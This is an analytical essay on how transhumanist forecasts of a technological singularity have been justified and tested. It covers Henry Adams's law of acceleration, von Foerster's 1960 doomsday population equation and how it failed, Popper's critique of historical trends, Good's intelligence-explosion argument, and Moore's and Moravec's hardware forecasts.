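# Laws of Progress and the Technological Singularity: How Transhumanist Forecasts Have Been Justified and Tested

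## What the singularity says about time, and what a law of progress would be

Transhumanism is a movement whose members want to use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing and bounded intelligence. It became organised in California in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More, and the World Transhumanist Association followed in 1998. Its members' interests range from life-extending diets to copying minds into computers. Many also expect a technological singularity, a break in history caused by accelerating technology or by greater-than-human intelligence. Some predict when it will happen and defend the date by appealing to laws of progress. The two best known are Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval, and the law of accelerating returns. The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed the second. He argues that evolutionary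 processes, including technology, speed up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. Other transhumanists, including More, want the same future but deny that anything guarantees it.

### One word, three claims

The word "singularity" has meant different things from the start. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of computer science, about technical progress so rapid that it seemed to approach a singularity beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and adds that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the event. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings in the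 literature, including the moment when progress is fastest and starts to slow, and literally infinite progress, which he says few if any people find plausible.

Three of the meanings matter most for forecasts, and *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) separates them clearly. One is a horizon, a time beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future because change has become too fast or too deep for human minds. Max More points out that this horizon need not have a fixed date. As progress accelerates, people can see fewer years ahead, but the horizon also moves forward as they approach it.

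The usual argument for a fixed horizon, that nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will do, proves less than it seems to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who reviewed the argument for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), illustrates it with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play at its level, but a spectator who cannot predict a single move can still predict that it will win.

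Another claim is that machine intelligence will improve itself in a runaway process and leave people behind. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a recent restatement, describes three possible feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models, and the chip production loop has the longest because it requires building factories.

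More himself expects a surge, a historically brief but continuous passage from the human to a posthuman condition, with different people at different stages and the rate of change never becoming infinite. He thought it would likely come around the middle of the 21st century, not before 2020 and probably not after 2100. Kurzweil agreed that there would be a surge but rejected the wall. He thought the growth rate would never become infinite and that somebody, possibly a superintelligence, would always be able to follow the changes as they happened.

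Yudkowsky complains that people mash these claims together. The claims support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong ones. Extending Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like contradicts the strong horizon claim that such predictions are impossible. It also contradicts the strong runaway claim that progress would leave the old curve for a faster one.

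### Processual and evental time

The historian Zoltán Boldizsár Simon (2019), in *The Transformation of Historical Time*, offers two terms for this conflict, processual and evental time. In processual time, something such as humanity, reason or freedom develops in stages out of the past and remains recognisably itself throughout. Simon traces this idea to the Enlightenment, between about 1750 and 1850. In evental time, change comes as a sudden, unprecedented break that creates a new subject. His favourite example is the technological singularity. In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, Simon writes that processual change alters the condition of a subject, while unprecedented change replaces the subject.

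Simon is describing expectations, and he says his argument does not depend on whether a singularity will occur. He also does not think that one view of time replaces the other. Simon and Tamm (2023), in *The Fabric of Historical Time*, describe historical time as a shifting arrangement of different kinds of time. Transhumanism combines a processual account of its past with an evental hope for the future. In a short essay on the movement, Simon notes that its members tell their own history as a continuation of the Enlightenment project of bettering the human condition, and then look forward to something better than the human condition.

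Dated forecasts of the singularity need both a steady trend and a break from it, as Vinge's essay shows. Computer hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, and largely on that basis Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He then described the event as a point where "our models must be discarded". A steady curve is a reason to expect something only if the future will resemble the past, and Vinge expected that resemblance to end.

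This is a tension but not yet a contradiction. A cook who watches a pan of water warm by five degrees a minute can predict when it will boil, even though the water stops warming at that rate once it does. The cook can do this because water is known to boil at about 100°C. A singularity forecaster needs a similar threshold, and the curve of past progress does not supply one. The forecaster also has a problem that the cook does not. If machines gradually take over designing machines, the curve should start to bend before the singularity, so the forecaster cannot rely on it even for the approach.

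Kurzweil avoids the tension by giving up the idea that the singularity is a break. In his view, the laws of technological evolution continue those of biological evolution and hold throughout. This is consistent, and it makes his singularity processual, meaning that it differs from earlier change only in degree.

### Four growth curves

How much we can infer about a future date from a past curve depends on the kind of curve. Four kinds recur in the debate, and people often call all of them "exponential".

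A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant doubling time. Its rate of change, X′, is proportional to its size, so X′ = gX, where g is a constant. At 3.5 per cent a year it doubles about every 20 years. A hundred doublings take about 2,000 years and still give a finite number.

In hyperbolic growth the doubling time shrinks towards zero. Suppose the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The doublings end in years 20, 30, 35, 37.5 and so on, approaching year 40. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 40 years, so the curve goes to infinity at year 40. The simplest equation that produces this behaviour is X′ = gX².

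Double exponential growth lies between these two. Its growth rate grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last, but its value is finite at every date. A logistic curve, or S-curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling K, because its growth rate falls as the remaining room, K − X, shrinks.

The table starts all four at 2. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

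| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 35 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 10.3 | 16 |
| 40 | 7.5 | 8 | 16 | infinite |
| 60 | 14 | 16 | 256 | – |
| 80 | 25 | 32 | 65,536 | – |
| 100 | 40 | 64 | 4.3 billion | – |

Only the hyperbolic curve implies a date by itself, because an exponential has no special point. Kurzweil speaks of the "knee of the curve", after which growth turns explosive, but the position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph's vertical axis. To get a date from an exponential, a forecaster must add a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and the date is only as reliable as the threshold. Vinge reports that at a 1992 workshop some experts thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected that the shortfall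 might be as much as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap closes in 20 years (2012) and the larger in 66 (2058).

A very small difference in one parameter can also determine whether a growth curve reaches infinity. Sandberg reviews the general equation X′ = gX^φ, in which φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds the making of new knowledge. If φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. A quantity growing at 3.5 per cent a year today would reach infinity in about 29 years if φ were 2, and in about 2,900 years if φ were 1.01.

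The roboticist Hans Moravec tried growth that is only slightly faster than proportional, which is even closer to the boundary between growth that stays finite and growth that reaches infinity in finite time. The solution to X′ = (1 + log X)X is a double exponential, which stays finite at all times. If the logarithm is squared, giving X′ = (1 + log² X)X, the solution is exp(tan t), which goes to infinity when t reaches π/2. It is hard to imagine historical data precise enough to tell these two equations apart.

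Some economists therefore rule out the explosive equations in advance, because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too hasty, and he seems right. Physicists keep Einstein's theory of gravity even though it also produces infinities, which they take as a sign of where the theory stops applying. A hyperbolic curve might likewise fit the past well and then fail as the date when it becomes infinite approaches, because something the model left out begins to matter. The model therefore can't be used to predict what happens at that date.

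Nothing physical can grow exponentially for ever, because even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light reaches a volume of space that grows only with the cube of time. Whether knowledge has a ceiling is much less clear, but if there is one, early data will not reveal it. A logistic curve's growth rate falls short of the matching exponential's by the fraction X/K, the current level divided by the ceiling. At 2 per cent of the ceiling the shortfall is therefore 2 per cent, far less than the error in most historical series. In the table, where the ceiling is 100, the two curves differ by about a fortieth after 20 years. With a ceiling of 10,000, the logistic curve would stand at 63.6 after a century, against 64 for the exponential. Even with a ceiling of 100, the logistic curve adds more each year than the year before until about year 112, when it is halfway up, so growth can accelerate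 for over a century and still be heading for a ceiling.

The same ambiguity affects the figures Kurzweil gave More. He said that computing power per unit of cost doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2002. He reads this as a double exponential, in which the doubling time should shrink by a constant ratio, from 3 years to 1.7 to 1. On a hyperbolic curve it should shrink by a constant amount, from 3 years to 2 to 1, and then reach 0 around the middle of this century, when the curve becomes infinite. Rounded to whole years, the two series are identical, so these figures don't establish Kurzweil's view that growth will never be infinite, though he may well be right.

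### Law, trend and contingency

If the shape of a curve cannot settle how it will continue, a forecaster needs some other reason to think it must continue in a particular way. A law of progress would be such a reason. It is a claimed regularity that fixes the course or pace of technical change whatever people choose. A trend is a pattern in past data that lasts only as long as the conditions producing it. Progress is contingent when it could have gone otherwise, because it depended on decisions, money, institutions or chance. Physical laws also hold only under certain conditions, so the question for a supposed law of progress is whether human choices are among its conditions.

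In their 2002 exchange, Kurzweil argued that progress follows a law. He said that two world wars, the Cold War and the Great Depression had not disrupted the underlying trends, and that progress flows around legal and ethical obstacles as a river flows around stones. More argued that progress is contingent. He thought a posthuman future was likely but would take hard work, wisdom and luck, and that a culture could turn against it. Vinge's position is between theirs. He wrote that if the singularity is possible, it will happen, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a country which bans it merely hands it to a rival. But he also thought that people could influence how it begins, even through small actions. His argument about incentives, even if sound, shows only that the singularity will happen if it is possible, not when. A dated forecast also needs a law that gives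 the pace of progress.

While the relevant conditions stay the same, a law and a trend produce the same data, so even a long, smooth curve is weak evidence for a law. Better evidence comes from cases where the conditions changed, such as when funding collapsed, a government banned a line of research, a country cut itself off, or an industry lost its customers. If the pace held anyway, that favours a law, but if it moved with the money or the policy, it was a trend.

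Kurzweil's appeal to wars and depressions is the right kind of evidence, but it also requires checking that these shocks reached the things on which progress depended. The Second World War disrupted a great deal, but it also led governments to pay for some of the first electronic computers, so a steady curve through the 1940s does not show that progress in computing did not depend on government decisions. Vinge named a condition that could fail. He wrote that if engineers proved unable to automate increasingly complex chip design, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s and the singularity might never come. Because the steady curve behind his forecast depended on that condition, it was a trend rather than a law.

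Forecasts made in advance are a better test than curves fitted afterwards. A forecaster can also hindcast, by giving a method only the data up to some past year and checking its predictions for the years that follow. Either way, the measure has to be fixed beforehand, because someone who can choose from many measures can usually find one that matches the forecast. Sandberg raises this worry about lists of major turning points in history. Recent events are better recorded and feel more dramatic, so such lists include more of them and seem to show acceleration. People who already believe in a particular kind of singularity are also the most likely to look for data that fit it.

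Finally, evidence must be able to contradict a law of progress. The law of accelerating returns allows for slowdowns by holding that when one technology exhausts its potential, a new one takes over and growth continues. That may be true, but if a proponent can describe any slowdown as the pause before the next technology, no slowdown can count against the law, and steady growth shouldn't count as evidence for it either. To make the law testable, someone has to say in advance which quantity will double, how often, and how many years of delay would count against it.

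## Early laws of acceleration and the doomsday date, 1904–1965

The American historian Henry Adams gave a measure of progress and its doubling time about sixty years before Moore's Law. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he measured progress by coal, because people in the nineteenth century had measured it that way. He estimated that the power the world got from coal had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold rise. He also estimated that engines got three or four times as much power from each ton at the end of the period as at the beginning, so the tonnage must have grown only 16 to 21 times.

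Adams checked the ten-year doubling against ocean steamers. In 1905 anyone could hire, for a small sum, 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean. Halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough for his purposes. The check is loose because it compares the rule with a single earlier date.

Up to this point Adams had described exponential growth with a constant doubling time. The acceleration came from his estimates for earlier centuries, for which he had no figures. He carried the ten-year doubling period back to 1820, then proposed a period of twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century, and perhaps for everything back to 1400. He thought a historian might do better with a "formula of squares", in which the attractive force of one century is squared to give the force of the next. He admitted that any other formula would do as well and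 that he had picked this one because it was simple. Growth very probably did speed up after 1800, but Adams assumed this in his calculations.

Adams nevertheless called the result a law as "definite and constant as any law of mechanics", which would not relax for human convenience. He wrote that forces had multiplied a thousand times or more since 1800, which fits ten doublings in a century (1,024). At that rate, he concluded, every American who lived into the year 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. World coal output rose only roughly sixfold over the twentieth century, and better engines and power stations came nowhere near making up the difference to a thousand. Adams had allowed for other outcomes, in which the mind might behave like a comet that swings round the sun and flies off, or like a plant that reaches its limits of growth.

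### Adams's dates, 1921 and 2025

Adams tried to date the end of the process in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, an essay finished on 1 January 1909 and included in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. The essay drew on the physicist Willard Gibbs's rule for the conditions under which phases such as ice, water and steam can exist together. Adams treated human thought as a substance that also changes phase, with attraction in place of pressure and acceleration in place of temperature. He considered it beyond dispute that thought had passed from a Religious Phase to a Mechanical Phase between about 1500 and 1700, in the age of Galileo, Bacon and Descartes. He dated the Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900.

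Adams applied the law of squares to find the lengths of the other phases. Each phase would move at the square of the previous phase's speed and last the square root of its length in years. Since the Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, the Religious Phase before it had lasted 90,000. The Electric Phase would last √300, or about seventeen and a half years, until 1917. An Ethereal Phase of some four years would follow, and in 1921 thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities". If the Mechanical Phase instead ran until 2000, the next two phases would last 20 years and about four and a half, and the end would come around 2025. Adams considered the difference negligible.

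This calculation is flawed because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. The table repeats Adams's calculation in four units.

| Unit | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
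| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2204 |

The dates 1921 and 2025 depend on measuring the phases in years, and nothing in history makes the year the right unit. Unlike a hyperbola, the series also has no built-in end date. Repeated square roots of a number above 1 approach 1 but never fall below it, so the phases would shrink towards a year each and continue for ever. Adams stopped after the Ethereal Phase because he took it to mean thought about thought, or pure mathematics and metaphysics, and could imagine little beyond it. He thought a long stationary period might follow, or control of cosmic forces.

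He called all this a guess, made "merely for the amusement of guessing". He also told physicists that if one arrangement failed to fit the facts, they should assign new values to the variables and try another. That is sensible advice for someone looking for a theory, but it means no particular failure could count against the idea that history follows a law of this kind.

### The doomsday equation

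In a 1958 obituary of John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam recalled him saying that progress appeared to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race" (quoted in Krüger 2021, *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*). Ulam's account is second-hand and includes no measure, cause or date. In complex analysis, a function near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no trend to follow, unlike a hyperbola near the point where it goes to infinity. Ulam did not record whether von Neumann meant the term in this technical sense, but if so, it fits an unpredictable future better than a runaway curve.

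In 1960 the Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. The paper presented a curve for world population growth, proposed a cause for that growth, and gave the date in its title.

They started from the ordinary equation for a growing population, dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of individuals and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and this gives a logistic curve. It fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes quite well. Von Foerster and his students thought people were different because they communicate. Creatures that can form coalitions may stop competing with one another and become, in effect, one player in a game against nature.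 A larger coalition should play the game better, so a should *rise* with N. They wrote this as a = a₀N^(1/k), which turns the growth equation into

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

and the solution is a hyperbola,

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k.

At the date t₀ the population becomes infinite. They called this date "doomsday".

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot modelled world population as N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where t₀ is the doomsday date. To find K, k and t₀, they collected 24 population estimates, running from the time of Christ almost to 1958, and discarded those that seemed merely to copy others. A least-squares fit gave t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990. The data typically deviated from the curve by about 7 per cent. Because k is so close to 1, population is almost inversely proportional to the time left, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Starting from 1960, the doublings come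 in 1993, 2010 and 2018. In the general growth equation X′ = gX^φ, the fit corresponds to φ = 2.01.

The table gives the formula's population and growth rate at the start of each year, along with the United Nations population estimate.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Formula's growth per year | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 1.5% | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 1.9% | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 3.0% | 5.7 |
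| 2010 | 10.9 | 5.9% | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 53% | 8.2 |

Some reports of the anniversary, such as UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), wrongly described the model as exponential. An exponential model would have caused no alarm. If population had kept growing at the formula's 1960 rate from its 1960 level, it would have reached about 7.5 billion in November 2026, which is less than the real figure. The formula reaches infinity only because it assumes that the growth rate keeps rising.

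The paper calculates that Charlemagne could have used its equation and the evidence of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This is good evidence that population had followed something like a hyperbola for a long time, but not evidence about what would happen after 1960, because each imaginary forecast is judged by how closely it matches the paper's own fitted date.

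"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also playfully extended the curve into the past. It gave about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, and a single person 200 billion years ago, far longer than any estimate of the age of the universe. The paper proposed following the curve into the future even though it plainly failed for the distant past.

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but the error band runs from 2021 to 2032. The *New York Times* reported in 1960 that von Foerster had looked near the centre of the band for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth, according to a *Science* news story excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The date was also his birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November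 13, 2026*, that the choice was a joke.

### How the curve did

Mathematicians and demographers objected at once. *Science* printed an exchange of letters, with a reply from von Foerster and his students (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, *Doomsday*, 1961). The historian Alan MacEachern reports in *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (SciTechDaily, 2026) that critics called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and that von Foerster's side defended both the mathematics and the conclusions. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, which draws on von Foerster's papers, describes how von Foerster wrote a withering rebuttal to one letter, then had to revise it in a hurry when the journal told him the letter was a joke.

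One of the demographers' objections was that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy takes. This is correct, and it means the curve had to fail before its final date. But the formula's doubling time drops below nine months only in the middle of 2025, so a critic relying on pregnancy alone would have had to accept the forecast for another 65 years. A stricter limit is the growth rate that births alone can produce. The highest rate any country has achieved this way is roughly 4 per cent a year, and the formula requires the whole world to grow at least that fast from 2002.

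Two years after the paper, the public health expert Harold Dorn was harsher, predicting that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". By the usual measure, Dorn was wrong by decades. MacEachern writes that the equation gave better projections than most demographers did through the 1970s and 1980s, and that the real population began to fall behind only around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. The two accounts roughly agree, because the population crossed the forecast curve at about that time.

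The doomsday formula's figure for 1975 was about 12 per cent too low. The gap narrowed during the 1980s because the formula's predicted growth was speeding up while actual population growth was slowing. Some of the formula's apparent accuracy in those years therefore arose because the two curves were about to cross.

The population growth rate departed from the formula thirty years before the total did, because the total is the sum of all earlier growth and keeps rising long after the rate has turned. The formula needed the rate to climb without limit, but it peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963 and then declined, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The peak came three years after the paper and one year after Dorn's remark. In an essay recorded by the SSC Podcast (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accordingly treats the singularity as having been due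 and then cancelled.

The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). Researchers marked the day with a conference in a Vienna palace. United Nations demographers expect the population to keep rising until the mid-2080s, peak at about 10.3 billion and then fall slightly by 2100. The forecast's error band has more than five years left to run, but the forecast has already failed. Cohen told Gibbs that it failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

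### Popper on trends and future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), published three years before the doomsday paper, the philosopher Karl Popper argued against the belief that social scientists can discover laws of historical development and use them to predict the future. Two of his arguments apply to the curve.

Popper argued that a trend is not a law. A scientist can make a prediction by combining a universal law with facts about the present. A trend can't be used this way because it depends on particular conditions, and Popper thought that people who believe in laws of history typically fail to imagine those conditions changing. He used population growth as his example, writing that a trend that had lasted for hundreds or thousands of years might change within a decade.

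The doomsday curve had fitted two thousand years of population data, but the growth rate began to fall in the third year after publication because people's reasons for having children changed. IBTimes UK lists easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities among the causes. The global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level.

Popper also pointed out that the history of the whole world is a single process, so nobody can test a supposed law of its development on a second case. Von Foerster and his students had chosen world population to smooth out migration and local fluctuations, but this left them with no other cases to compare. Records of individual countries already available in 1960 included some that contradicted their assumption. In France, for example, birth rates had been falling for more than a century while the country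 grew richer.

It is unclear whether von Foerster and his colleagues had claimed a law at all. According to their paper's subtitle, population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has grown, which describes a trend and leaves open whether it will continue. They also proposed changing the trend. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, they argued, people should cut the birth rate to about half and have just over two children per family, with some control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population steady. The computer scientist Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). He describes it as a way of urging people to act before the planet's limits forced the change. On this reading, von Foerster agreed with Popper that past data are a poor guide to systems that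 adapt.

Rocha's reading fits the end of the paper better than the middle, where the authors concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, because it had done so for a hundred. They accepted that people might change their minds about having children but assumed that inventions would keep coming. The birth rate then halved without any peoplo-stat, as couples made their own decisions. MacEachern observes that the world did what the paper recommended, but he offers no evidence that the paper was the reason, and the causes that IBTimes UK lists make that unlikely.

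Popper's other argument is that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and people cannot use scientific methods to predict what they will discover later, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it.

A forecaster can reasonably reply that predicting a rate does not require predicting the discoveries behind it. An insurance company can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. The doomsday paper, for example, named no crop or fertiliser, and nobody in 1960 could have listed the ones farmers would be using in 2000. Yet the paper forecast that food production would keep pace with population, and production broadly did so as the population rose from 3 billion to more than 8 billion. Popper could accept this, since he wrote that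 his argument left room for some social predictions, such as the economist's prediction that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

This reply is weaker than it seems, though. The insurer relies on houses, wiring and fire brigades staying much as they are, and a forecaster of technical progress relies in the same way on money, researchers and demand. If those conditions change, the rate changes too. New knowledge can also change the conditions directly. American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960, the year of the paper, and nobody could have predicted its effects from two thousand years of population estimates. Popper's argument about knowledge therefore rules out detailed foresight but not forecasts of rates. His argument about trends applies to rates as well, and it explains why the doomsday curve failed.

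### Good's argument from a mechanism

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, gave a reason to expect an intelligence explosion that did not rely on extrapolating a historical curve. His essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined such a machine, in a passage that Krüger quotes, as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected each machine to design a better one, and he concluded that the first would be the last invention that people need ever make.

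Popper's objection to trends has little force against Good's argument, because Good does not assume that past trends will continue. The reply about rates also leaves out a possibility raised by Good's argument, that one invention might change the rate of all later invention. Records of past rates would give no sign of such a change.

The argument has gaps. Good compares the machine with any single person, but large teams design real computers over many years, so a machine that beats each engineer separately might still fall short of the whole industry. The more serious gap is that repeated improvement need not lead to an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine then improves on its designer, but none ever reaches 120. For an explosion, the gains must not shrink too fast, and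 the time needed for each new design must not grow too long. Whether these conditions hold depends on how hard the design problem becomes, which does not follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. The same feedback could therefore produce a curve that levels off, an exponential or a hyperbola.

For the same reason, the mechanism does not imply a date. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but he based that forecast on a separate judgement about computers.

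Good's argument, like the one behind the doomsday equation, describes a feedback loop. In the doomsday argument, more people meant better cooperation, better cooperation improved living conditions, and better conditions led to more people. Cooperation and invention kept working after 1960, but the last link broke because people who lived better chose to have fewer children. In Good's loop, a better designer produces a better design, which becomes the next designer. Someone must still decide to build each machine and pay for it, unless machines have taken over that decision too.

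## Moore's Law and the first dated forecasts, 1965–1998

Good gave no date, and later forecasters based theirs on the falling cost of computing. The best-known evidence for that fall is an article by Gordon Moore, research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker. The trade magazine *Electronics* printed it in April 1965, the same year as Good's essay. Moore wanted to persuade engineers that integrated circuits would become cheap enough to use almost everywhere. He made no claim about machine intelligence, and he projected his trend only ten years ahead.

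### What Moore claimed

An integrated circuit has many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon, called a chip. If a maker puts a few components on each chip, the cost of handling and packaging is spread over only those few. If the maker puts on too many, more chips contain a flaw and must be discarded. The cost per component is lowest somewhere in between. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore estimated that this lowest cost came at about 50 components per chip in 1965. He expected it to come at about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make.

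Moore observed that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component had doubled roughly every year. He had very few data points, beginning with a single transistor in 1959. He projected ten more doublings over the next ten years, from about 64 components (2⁶) to about 65,000 (2¹⁶) in 1975. He saw no reason for the rate to change much in that time but thought the longer term less certain.

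In 1975 Moore, who had since co-founded Intel, reviewed the forecast at an engineering conference. The yearly doubling had broadly held, although he now counted components on the most complex chips rather than at the lowest cost per component. He attributed the growth to bigger chips, finer features, and what he called cleverness, meaning designs that wasted less silicon. He thought designers had already made nearly all the possible gains from cleverness, so he expected the pace to slow by about 1980 to one doubling every two years. Over a decade, that change reduces growth from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32.

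Moore treated the doubling as a trend. He knew some of the conditions behind it and changed his forecast when one was about to fail. People were already starting to call it a law, a name most accounts credit to the Caltech engineer Carver Mead. The two-year pace then lasted for decades, with some variation.

### From components to calculations per dollar

A forecaster who wants to get from Moore's component counts to thinking machines has to add several steps, the easiest of which is speed. Smaller transistors also switched faster. The familiar figure of 18 months came from David House, an Intel executive who combined the growth in components and speed to estimate how quickly chip performance would double. Moore later pointed out that he had never given that number.

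In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) used 150 machines to chart how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). He found a thousandfold gain over hand calculation between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980, equivalent to doubling every four years and then every two. He put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

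Moore's explanation cannot cover most of this curve, because there were no chips in its first six decades. The early gains came from mechanical calculators, electromechanical machines, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Moravec offered an economic explanation for the longer curve. He wrote that after the war, the industry took doubling every two years for granted. Companies that wanted to grow tried to beat that rate, and companies that fell behind lost business.

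Moravec used the same explanation to answer people who thought the curve was about to end. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were about 3 micrometres wide, experienced engineers published many articles arguing that they could not get much smaller because the parts would overheat, stray radiation would corrupt the memory, and the wires would interfere with one another. But solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, and companies paid to develop them once they needed them. He concluded that "Where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way."

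Moravec's account is persuasive as history, but it gives no reason for the doubling to continue if chip makers stop believing that enough customers will pay for the next generation. It also assumes that laboratories will always have further advances in reserve. This was true in the 1970s, but no amount of money guarantees it.

### Moravec's yardstick for the brain

Moravec's curve is roughly exponential, so it gives a date only when combined with a threshold. He based his threshold on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that did a similar job.

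The retina sends its output to the brain along about a million fibres, each carrying a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image. It handles roughly ten images a second. Robot-vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach that level in the 2020s. He used that price because he thought humanlike machines make economic sense only when they cost less than humans.

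It is easy to repeat the last step with other numbers. By Moravec's account, $1,000 bought about 1 MIPS in 1990. Doubling that every year gives about 250 MIPS in 1998. If the brain requires B MIPS and price-performance doubles every T years, the date is

1998 + T × log₂(B / 250).

The table gives the year for five values of B and the three doubling times that Moravec reported for the period after the war.

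| Brain estimate (MIPS) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2010 | 2016 | 2022 |
| 10 million | 2013 | 2021 | 2029 |
| 100 million (Moravec) | 2017 | 2026 | 2035 |
| 1 billion | 2020 | 2031 | 2042 |
| 10 billion | 2023 | 2036 | 2049 |

A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power equals about 3.3 doublings (log₂10). It moves the forecast date by a little over three years if computing power doubles every year, by five years if it doubles every 18 months, and by less than seven if it doubles every two years. The doubling time matters more, since lengthening it from one year to two delays the date by 18 years under Moravec's own brain estimate.

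This matters because the brain estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square, but anatomists measure its area at about 11 square centimetres. With his thickness of half a millimetre, the larger area makes the brain less than 3,000 times as large as the retina and cuts the requirement to about 3 million MIPS.

Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, doubted that the retina was a good yardstick, because it is flat and highly specialised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also preferred to count neurons. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which implies 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but by his own numbers it was too large. He then counted signals between columns of cells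 in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS.

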